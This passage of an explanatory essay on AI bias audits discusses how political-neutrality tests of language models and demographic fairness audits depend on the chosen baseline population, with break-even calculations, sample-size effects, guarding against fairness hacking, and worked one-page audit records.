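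Some of that change came from replacing a four-point scale with a yes-or-no vote. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a lean on general questions will carry over to concrete decisions. Grok 4.20 voted no on 45 of the 48 referendums and rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates, which suggests a bias toward the status quo more than an ideology.

The models' votes matched the national result from 60.4% of the time (Grok 4.20) to 97.9% (GPT-5.4). The higher figure is weak evidence that GPT-5.4 shares Swiss voters' views, because the prompts gave the title and date of past votes and the model may have memorized some results. Matching the result also doesn't mean reflecting the public as a whole, since the winning side in the closest referendum had only 50.4% of the vote.

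### Equal treatment of opposing requests

AI companies have mostly avoided population baselines. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a paired test in which two requests on the same topic come from opposing political sides. The test has 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics. Another model grades whether the two responses are equally helpful, whether they acknowledge opposing views and whether either is a refusal.

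In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) reports 98.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, and a fall in refusals from 5.1% to 2.1%.

This method puts the center halfway between whichever two positions the evaluator pairs. Suppose one request asks the model to defend a 50% top tax rate. If the opposing request asks it to defend a 30% rate, the implied center is 40%. If the opposing request asks it to defend abolishing the tax, the implied center is 25%. A model could treat both pairs evenly, but that wouldn't show which center is right. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), which introduces a similar test, pairs Obama with Reagan and socialism with capitalism. These pairs are reasonable, but another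 evaluator might pair Obama with George W. Bush.

The average also depends on how much each topic counts. Anthropic gives every pair equal weight and acknowledges that an ideal test might weight topics by their importance to the public. A model that treats both sides evenly on 140 of the 150 topics scores 93%, but if the other ten topics account for 40% of political conversations, users will get even treatment in only 60% of them.

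The test is in English and mainly covers US politics. *Clash of Languages* (2026) applies the same grading criteria in other languages and finds that a model's neutrality shifts with the language of the prompt. A good score on the English test therefore doesn't show that the model is neutral in another language.

Graders can also disagree about what counts as even treatment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of individual pairs, and human graders agreed with each other on 85%. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. The two AI graders differed most on Llama 4.

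#### OpenAI's test

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A grader scores each response for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side when several legitimate views exist
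- refusing without a good reason

The standard here is OpenAI's own policy on objectivity. The company wrote reference responses to illustrate that policy and used them to check the grader. The policy requires coverage of both sides only where there are "multiple, legitimate viewpoints", so someone still has to decide which viewpoints qualify.

On a scale where 0 is best, the older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models' scores were about 30% lower than their predecessors'. Strongly worded liberal prompts affected the models' objectivity more than strongly worded conservative ones did. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. That figure partly reflects how rarely people ask about politics. If one response in 1,000 were political and 5% of those were biased, the overall rate would be 0.005%.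 Judging how the model handles politics requires the rate among political responses.

### Slant as users see it

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall let users decide what counts as slanted. They showed Americans anonymized answers from 24 models on 30 political topics and asked them to compare the answers' slant. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 judgments from 10,007 people. Both Democrats and Republicans thought nearly all the models leaned toward Democratic views. They rated Google's models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted.

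The lean varied by topic. Users saw nearly all the models' responses as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions, according to Stanford GSB. One widely used model leaned left on 24 topics, according to the study's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025). When the researchers instructed the models to be neutral, the answers became more ambivalent and users saw them as less slanted.

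With this method, the center is where the raters see no slant, so it can depend on who the raters are. Suppose that, on a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), Democrats rate an answer at +0.1 and Republicans rate it at −0.3. A panel with equal numbers from each party would rate the answer at −0.1 on average, slightly left of center. A panel that was 80% Democrats would rate it at +0.02, slightly right of center.

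The main finding avoids this problem because both parties agreed on the direction. It is strong evidence of how Americans perceived those models, though developers have since replaced most of them. It doesn't show that the answers were wrong or one-sided, since an accurate answer can seem slanted to someone who is mistaken about the facts. Raters in another country might also place the political center elsewhere.

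### Presenting a range of reasonable views

A model can also answer a political question by describing several views. Researchers call this Overton pluralism, after the "Overton window", the range of opinions that people treat as acceptable in public debate. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends measuring two things:

coverage = supported views the model presents / all supported views

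validity = supported views the model presents / all views the model presents

A supported view is one that people hold or regard as defensible. If there are five such views and a model presents four of them along with four that nobody supports, its coverage is 80% and its validity is 50%. If only coverage were measured, a model could improve its score by listing every position it could generate.

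This approach requires deciding which views count, but not where the center is. Each view that counts is weighted equally, as religions are under an equal-category baseline. Suppose five views have the support of 60%, 25%, 10%, 4% and 1% of the public. A model that presents the three most popular covers 100% of the views that count if the threshold is 5% support, but only 60% if it is 1%.

The baseline also depends on who supplies the views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a 60-question benchmark that groups participants by opinion and estimates how well a response represents each group. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes another benchmark, PluralEval, which takes its opinions from online-style crowd discussions. Neither benchmark can include a view that none of its participants expressed.

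*Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites a finding by Poole-Dayan and colleagues that models that covered a range of views better tended to score lower on political neutrality. A cautious, centrist answer may offend few readers and still leave out what many of them think. An evaluator therefore shouldn't treat a good neutrality score as evidence that a model represents a range of opinion.

### The federal neutrality rules

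On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. That December, the White House budget office issued guidance in a memo by its director, Russell Vought, titled *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memo quotes the principles, which require models to be truthful on factual questions and to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't favor ideological dogmas.

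Neither the quoted principles nor the guidance defines a baseline. They don't name a population whose opinions a model should match, explain how to find a neutral midpoint, or set a maximum gap. Agencies must ask vendors for documents such as a usage policy and a description of the model, and must provide for user feedback. They may also ask for the results of a vendor's own bias tests, and the guidance gives paired political prompts as an example. A vendor can therefore choose the topics, prompt pairs and grader for these tests.

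Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies, and the Department of Energy (2026) has issued instructions for its own contracts. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. Andrew Hall, one of the slant study's researchers, noted in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that the administration's mandate didn't yet explain how to define or measure ideological bias. The budget office's guidance gives agencies something to request but doesn't settle that question.

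Comparing a model's opinions with the public's would be poor evidence of some violations of the neutrality principle, which forbids developers to "intentionally encode" partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A gap between the two doesn't show that anyone intended it, much as a hiring gap alone may not prove intentional discrimination.

### Questions that have a factual answer

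The truthfulness principle raises a strong objection to matching public opinion. Suppose 30% of adults believe antibiotics kill viruses. A model that agreed with them 30% of the time would represent the public perfectly and give the wrong answer to three users in ten. The baseline for this question should be the evidence, or relevant experts' conclusions from it if the evaluator can't judge the evidence directly.

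Paired tests can run into the same problem. Anthropic's grader checks whether the two responses give similarly strong evidence. If most research supports one side, a model can meet that criterion only by overstating the weaker case or understating the stronger one. It could still give both users equal help with a persuasive essay while describing the evidence accurately. Anthropic lists factual accuracy as a separate aim, so an evaluator should check it separately.

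Defenders of opinion baselines can reply that most political disputes also involve values, which experts have no special authority to settle. Most of Westwood and colleagues' topics involved such values. Santurkar and colleagues also don't recommend matching the public on everything. They warn that a model that perfectly reflected human opinion could reproduce human biases, and they offer OpinionQA as a way to examine models rather than a score to maximize.

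The reply is convincing for value questions, but many disputes also involve questions of fact. Economists can estimate how many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate, but their expertise doesn't settle how to weigh those losses against better pay for other workers. An evaluator can check the model's job estimate against research, and use a population's views or a paired test to assess how the model weighs jobs against pay.

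Deciding which parts are factual can itself introduce a slant, so the evaluator should publish that classification and have people from different parties review it. Experts' opinions on the value question are a poor substitute for the public's. Experts are unusually well educated, and the European survey suggests that models' outputs already lean toward the values of more educated people.

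## Testing the finding against other baselines and recording the choice

If an evaluator compares a model's political answers with the views of US adults, critics will probably say the right comparison was voters, the model's users, or people worldwide. Baselines drawn from labor markets or applicant pools are open to the same objection. Before publishing, the evaluator should therefore test whether a different baseline would change the finding, and then record why they chose this one.

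### The break-even baseline

The break-even baseline is the value at which a finding of disparity would appear or disappear. It comes from running the standard-deviation test backward. Instead of fixing the baseline and calculating z, the evaluator fixes z and solves for the baseline. If x of n outcomes went to the group and the threshold is k standard deviations, the two solutions are

p = (2x + k² ± k√(k² + 4x(1 − x/n))) / (2(n + k²))

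The plus sign gives the baseline above which the group has a significant shortfall, and the minus sign gives the baseline below which it has a significant surplus.

Hazelwood had 15 Black teachers among 405 new hires. That count is two standard deviations from the number expected under a baseline of 2.2% or 6.1%, and three standard deviations below the number expected under 7.7%. Every baseline from 7.7% up therefore leads to the same result at either threshold, and that covers four-fifths of the range between the two sides' figures of 5.7% and 15.4%. It was enough to decide whether the right baseline was above or below about 6% or 8%, depending on the threshold, without working out exactly how far the city's hiring policy had distorted the 15.4%.

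That question is much easier to answer with evidence. The earlier rough calculation put about 14,000 teachers in the county outside the city, 5.7% of them Black, and about 5,000 in the city, 42% of them Black. Adding just 3% of the city's teachers to the county's would raise the baseline to 6.1%, and adding 16% would raise it to 7.7%. If only 30% of the city's teachers would have been Black without its policy, the shares needed to reach those baselines are about 4% and 24%. Since a third of Hazelwood's new teachers lived in the city, it is hard to believe that fewer than one in twenty of the city's teachers would have considered working there. It is less clear that one in four would have, so an evaluator who insists on three standard deviations would still need evidence such as applicants' home addresses.

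Justice Stevens did something similar in his U.S. Supreme Court dissent, without the formula. He assumed that the correct figure lay between the two and that fair hiring would have produced perhaps 30 or 40 Black teachers. That implies a baseline of 7.4% to 9.9%, and nearly all of this range is above both break-even values. He also noted that some other districts in the county had staffs that were 10% Black.

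The break-even value also shows how weak the district's own comparison was. The 5.7% figure produces no significant gap, but a figure less than half a percentage point away would.

If the break-even value is far outside the range of plausible baselines, the dispute over the baseline can't change the finding. If it is inside the range, the evaluator knows which part of the range to investigate. In an audit with many categories, no single percentage describes the baseline, but the evaluator can move gradually from one distribution to another and note where the result changes. Switching directly between two distributions, as Zheng and colleagues did with population shares and equal shares, shows only whether the result changes.

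### Significance when outputs are nearly free

Hazelwood couldn't hire another 2,000 teachers to strengthen a statistical test, but an evaluator can generate another 2,000 software developers for very little money. Women are 21% of software developers in the US data that Jiang and colleagues used. Suppose a model's share is 15%, however many developers it generates:

| Outputs | Women | Gap from 21%, in standard deviations | Upper break-even baseline, at two standard deviations |
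|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6 | 0.9 | 29.4% |
| 200 | 30 | 2.1 | 20.7% |
| 2,000 | 300 | 6.6 | 16.7% |

The model is equally skewed in every row, so an evaluator could avoid reporting a significant disparity by stopping at 40 outputs, or obtain one by generating more. With about 27,000 outputs, even a share of 20.5% would be two standard deviations below the baseline. Samples of this order are realistic, since Van der Linden and colleagues' 1.5 million profiles come to about 9,000 for each combination of model and occupation, enough to make a gap of one percentage point significant.

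An evaluation report should begin with the size of the gap. Here the gap is six percentage points, and women appear 0.71 times as often as the baseline predicts. Both numbers are useful because a fall from 2% to 1% is only one percentage point but halves the group's share.

#### A threshold for gaps that matter

The evaluator also has to say how large a gap would matter, which depends on what the system does. If 100,000 women apply through a screening tool, a gap of one percentage point in the selection rate means about 1,000 fewer of them get an interview. In a set of 100 stock pictures, the same gap means one fewer woman, which is much harder to object to.

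Once the evaluator has set a threshold, a larger sample is useful again because it measures the gap more precisely. With 2,000 outputs, two standard deviations on either side of 15% gives a range of about 13.4% to 16.6%, so the gap from 21% is between 4.4 and 7.6 points. That is clearly more than a threshold of three points and clearly less than one of ten. With a threshold of five points, the result is undecided, and the evaluator would need over 5,000 outputs to settle it if the share stayed at 15%. With only 200 outputs, the gap could be anywhere from 1 to 11 points, so the result would be undecided for all three thresholds.

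The threshold also has a break-even baseline. If gaps of less than five points don't matter, a baseline below 20% produces no finding of a shortfall, regardless of the number of outputs. For a generative model, this break-even baseline is usually better to publish than the one in the table, which moves toward 15% as the sample grows.

#### Uncertainty that more outputs cannot reduce

The baseline may also be an estimate, like the survey figures for small areas. If the 21% came from a survey of only 400 developers, the gap with 2,000 outputs is 2.7 standard deviations, not 6.6. Even an unlimited number of outputs would raise it to only 2.9.

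The choice of prompts is another source of error. In *Position*, Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026) produced 3,200 outputs from a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, about men and women who were Christian or Muslim. They used four kinds of prompt and counted stereotyped keywords. Under a rule that flags any group whose rate exceeds 5%, the model failed for all four groups when it continued a story, with a highest rate of 23%, and for none when it wrote a personnel memo, with a highest rate of 4%. When they reran the same prompts with different random seeds, the corresponding rate varied only between 9.4% and 12.5%.

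Two thousand outputs from one prompt are good evidence about that prompt but weak evidence about others. Suppose an evaluator uses 20 prompts, and women's share varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard error of the average is then at least 10 / √20, or 2.2 points, so a six-point gap is at most 2.7 standard errors. To reduce the uncertainty further, the evaluator needs more prompts. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in a report for NIST, the US standards institute, use statistical models that separate such sources of variation in benchmark scores.

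#### A larger sample with the wrong baseline

A bigger sample can make a wrong baseline more misleading. Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026), in *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, tested this on simulated cities. They had built the decision systems themselves, so they knew which were fair. They paired people with similar qualifications and counted the pairs in which the person from the area with more of the protected group got the worse outcome. In one set of fair cities, outcomes clustered by area for legitimate reasons, such as local job markets.

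Testing against a baseline that ignored this clustering flagged 11.0% of the fair cities with 400 residents, 16.4% of those with 800 and 21.4% of those with 1,600. With the correct baseline, the rate stayed close to 5% at every size. Larger samples made it easier to detect the real difference between the outcomes and the first baseline, which existed because that baseline was wrong.

A threshold borrowed from another audit can go wrong in the same way. Luck alone produces some unfavorable pairs, so even a fair system scores above zero, by an amount that depends on who lives where. Jafta and colleagues set a threshold of 0.0441 using cities without the clustering and applied it to two others. The threshold wrongly flagged City A, which was fair but scored 0.0468, and missed the unfairness in City B, which scored 0.0405.

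They then simulated fair outcomes for each city's own residents and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the resulting scores. The thresholds were 0.0508 for City A and 0.0396 for City B, and both verdicts were correct, though they chose these two cities to illustrate the point. Across all the fair cities with clustering, the change cut false alarms from 9.2% to 3.4% in the version of the audit a real auditor could carry out. It also lowered the detection rate for unfair cities from 27.4% to 22.4%, so a city that passes may well be unfair.

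The simulations concern decisions about real people in particular places, so the exact rates won't carry over to invented characters. An evaluator can still use the method by simulating a model that matches the baseline exactly, with the same number of outputs and the same categories, and seeing what scores it gets before deciding which scores are high.

### Choosing the baseline after seeing the results

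An evaluator who already knows that 40% of the CEOs in a model's outputs are women can pick whichever baseline gives the preferred finding. That share is too high compared with the share of women among actual chief executives and too low compared with their share of all residents. The temptation affects both developers who want a clean result and critics who want a striking one. They can give in to it without being dishonest, because people look harder for problems with a baseline when they dislike its result.

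Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, describe two related practices. One is to keep the same metric but add or drop sensitive attributes until the result looks acceptable. The other is to search for a metric by which the system looks fair. They compare both to p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and report the one that reaches significance. In their view, existing remedies for p-hacking work for the first practice, but remedies for the second are still at an early stage of development.

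Searching for a convenient baseline is closer to the second practice, and the usual statistical corrections don't prevent it. If an evaluator tests ten unrelated attributes and none has a real gap, there is still about a 37% chance that at least one will show a gap of two standard deviations. A stricter threshold makes such flukes less likely, and repeating the test exposes them because they rarely recur. But the gap between a model's 40% and the residents' 49.8% is real and will recur every time, so a second team that uses the same baseline will confirm the finding without showing that the baseline was right.

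Less obvious settings can have the same effect. Jafta and colleagues' baseline includes a smooth map of the regional variation that counts as legitimate, and a regulator chooses how detailed the map can be. In tests where the audit had perfect information about residents, it detected 46.6% of unfair cities with one setting but 14.6% with a more detailed map, because the more detailed map also fitted much of the unfairness. Someone who could choose the setting after seeing the outcomes could clear most of the unfair systems and give a defensible reason for the choice.

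#### Declaring the baseline beforehand

The most direct remedy is to choose the baseline before looking at the outputs. Jafta and colleagues recommend recording the choice in a time-stamped audit plan, much as medical researchers register a clinical trial. They would also have a regulator, rather than the auditor, decide who is comparable and which differences are legitimate, with advice from experts and the people affected. The auditor would then do the calculations.

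A useful declaration specifies the claim, the population, the exact source table and year, the prompts, the number of outputs and the smallest gap that matters. "We will compare the results with census data" is too vague, because it lets researchers choose later among residents, adults and workers as the baseline.

A baseline declared in advance can still be a poor choice. The evaluator may also have had an idea of the result when choosing it. Anyone who has read earlier audits can guess that a new model will probably depict most CEOs as women, and a developer may have already run the test privately. It helps if the person who chooses the baseline has not seen the model's outputs, but that may be hard to arrange inside a company.

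Evaluators should also correct the planned baseline when it turns out to be wrong. They may discover, for example, that the prompt "a painter" produces artists, when the plan compares them with construction painters. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from a network of nine countries and the European Union, recommends that evaluators who refine a test document what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. For a baseline, this means publishing the results under both the original plan and the corrected one.

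#### Reporting each plausible baseline

An evaluator who can't defend one baseline over another should report both, as Jiang and colleagues did with their workforce and even-split targets. Social scientists can extend this to a multiverse analysis, which repeats a study under every defensible combination of choices. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) describes one that produced very different fairness scores for a single model. According to *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026), the aim is to find the conditions under which a finding holds, weakens or changes direction, and researchers should ideally plan the analysis before they begin.

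The difficulty is deciding which baselines are defensible. If any baseline can join the list, someone who dislikes a finding can add a few bad ones and call the result fragile. Every baseline on the list should therefore be a way to test the same claim. The makeup of Hazelwood's pupils, for instance, doesn't belong on a list of baselines for its teachers.

Counting how many baselines agree is also a mistake. Four of five might show a shortfall only because those four are all versions of the resident population.

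#### Asking the other side for a number

Proposing a better baseline is much harder than saying that one is distorted. The Hazelwood school district called only one witness, who testified about the total numbers of applicants and hires. Stevens noted that the district had argued in the trial court for a labor market even broader than the government's. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the district argued for the county alone.

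An evaluator can reduce this kind of shifting by asking the developer, before the test, which population it would accept and why. A developer that has named a population will find it harder to object later. It may also know something useful, such as that unlicensed applicants never reach the tool. If the developer objects after seeing the results, the evaluator can give the break-even value and ask for evidence that the right figure is on the other side of it. The evaluator should ask the same of critics who think the chosen baseline is too lenient.

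An objection that doesn't include a number shouldn't be enough to dismiss a finding. But the other side's silence doesn't prove the evaluator right, particularly if the developer has the data and the evaluator doesn't.

### What published guidance asks evaluators to record

Official guidance covers the statistics better than the choice of population. NIST released a draft guide to automated benchmark tests in January 2026, with comments open until March 31. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers setting objectives, running tests and reporting results. The NAAIMES guide builds on that draft and tells evaluators to define what they are measuring first. It also says baselines should be statistically robust, but this refers to comparisons such as human performance on a test. The guide excludes tests of how a model tends to behave, as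 well as the interpretation of results, so most bias audits fall outside its scope.

The Royal Statistical Society's *AI is Statistics* (2026) recommends that regulators adopt a common framework requiring measures of uncertainty, results for subgroups and tests of robustness. Flynn's later *AI Reg Needs Statistics* (2026) lists clear statistical guidance for organizations among the things regulators should provide. The proposed framework would improve many audits, but an evaluator could meet all three requirements and still choose an unsuitable baseline, for example by comparing teachers with pupils.

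Vladimirova and colleagues propose a "Fairness Card" to accompany any claim that a generative model is fair or has improved. Its eight required fields include the prompts, the harms in scope, the treatment of refusals and the reasons for any pass mark, but none covers the population the outputs are compared with. They acknowledge that developers could still game the card by choosing flattering prompts. Evaluators could also choose a flattering baseline, but recording it would at least let readers see the choice and dispute it.

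### A one-page record

The record below has seven entries, and the last column shows what can be settled with evidence and what someone has to decide. Both examples are invented, except for the national figures in the second.

#### A language-model screener

A hospital uses a language model to shortlist applicants for nursing posts. The model scores 4,000 applicants, 1,000 of them Black, and shortlists 200, 30 of them Black.

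| Entry | Record | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model's shortlisting disadvantages Black applicants. A shortfall of five percentage points or more matters. | Value judgment |
| Population | Everyone the model scored, 25% of them Black | Evidence, once the claim is fixed |
| Reason | The model could have advanced or rejected every one of them. | Evidence about how the hospital uses the tool |
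| Source and date | The hospital's applicant log, March to June 2026, with race as applicants reported it | Evidence |
| Weights | Each applicant counts once. Internal transfers have no weight, because the model did not screen them. | Evidence, once the claim is fixed |
| Rejected alternatives | Nurses in the metropolitan area (18% Black), because that would also test recruitment. Applicants with five years' experience, because the complaint is about that requirement. | Evidence for the percentage; value judgment on which requirements to accept |
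| Break-even value | 20.7% at two standard deviations, 24.1% at three | Arithmetic, but the choice of two or three is a convention |

Black applicants are 15% of those who advanced, ten points below the baseline, and the gap is 3.3 standard deviations. Suppose the vendor objects that 1,000 of the applicants had no nursing license. Nobody disputes that the job requires one, and the model checks for it. Among the 3,000 applicants with a license, 22% are Black. That figure is a reasonable alternative baseline and falls between the two break-even values. Using it shrinks the gap to seven points, or 2.4 standard deviations. The finding is weaker but still exceeds the five-point threshold, and the hospital should report both results.

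Using the metropolitan figure of 18% as the baseline would reverse the finding, since 15% is only three points, or 1.1 standard deviations, below it. The evaluator rejected that baseline because Black nurses made up a larger share of applicants than of the local profession, and the model could cancel out that difference without the comparison showing it. A reader who saw the metropolitan figure without this explanation might suspect the evaluator of hiding it.

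#### An image generator

A charity wants pictures of software developers for posters inviting students to a coding club. An evaluator makes 100 pictures from each of 20 prompts, and 300 of the 2,000 developers are women.

| Entry | Record | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The pictures represent women unfairly for this use. A shortfall of ten percentage points or more matters. | Value judgment |
| Population | US residents, 49.8% of them women | Value judgment on whom to count; evidence for the share |
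| Reason | The posters invite people into the field and do not describe who works in it now. | Evidence about the purpose; value judgment that residents should count for it |
| Source and date | United Nations population figures, 2024. Two people labeled every picture, in October 2026. | Evidence |
| Weights | Every resident counts equally. | Value judgment |
| Rejected alternatives | Current software developers (21% women), because the posters do not aim to match the workforce. Equal categories (50%), because the charity will use the same rule for race, where small groups would get very large shares. | Value judgment; evidence for the percentages |
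| Break-even value | 25%, which is the observed 15% plus the ten-point threshold | Arithmetic, with a threshold that is a value judgment |

The shortfall from the residents' share of 49.8% is almost 35 points, and no plausible error in the population figures could bring that share down to the break-even value of 25%. The workforce share, 21%, is below the break-even value, and the shortfall from it is only six points, too small to matter by the evaluator's own threshold. That shortfall would still be 6.6 standard deviations if the outputs were independent, so an evaluator who relied on significance alone would report a disparity with either baseline and miss that the finding depends on which one is used.

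More pictures or a better survey wouldn't resolve that disagreement. Someone who thinks the posters should show the profession as it is can accept every measurement in the record and still reject the baseline population and the reason for choosing it. The charity, with advice from the students it hopes to attract, is in a better position to choose the population than the person who counted the pictures. If it later wants to reuse the pictures in a leaflet about who works in software, it will need a new record, because 21% would then be the natural baseline.
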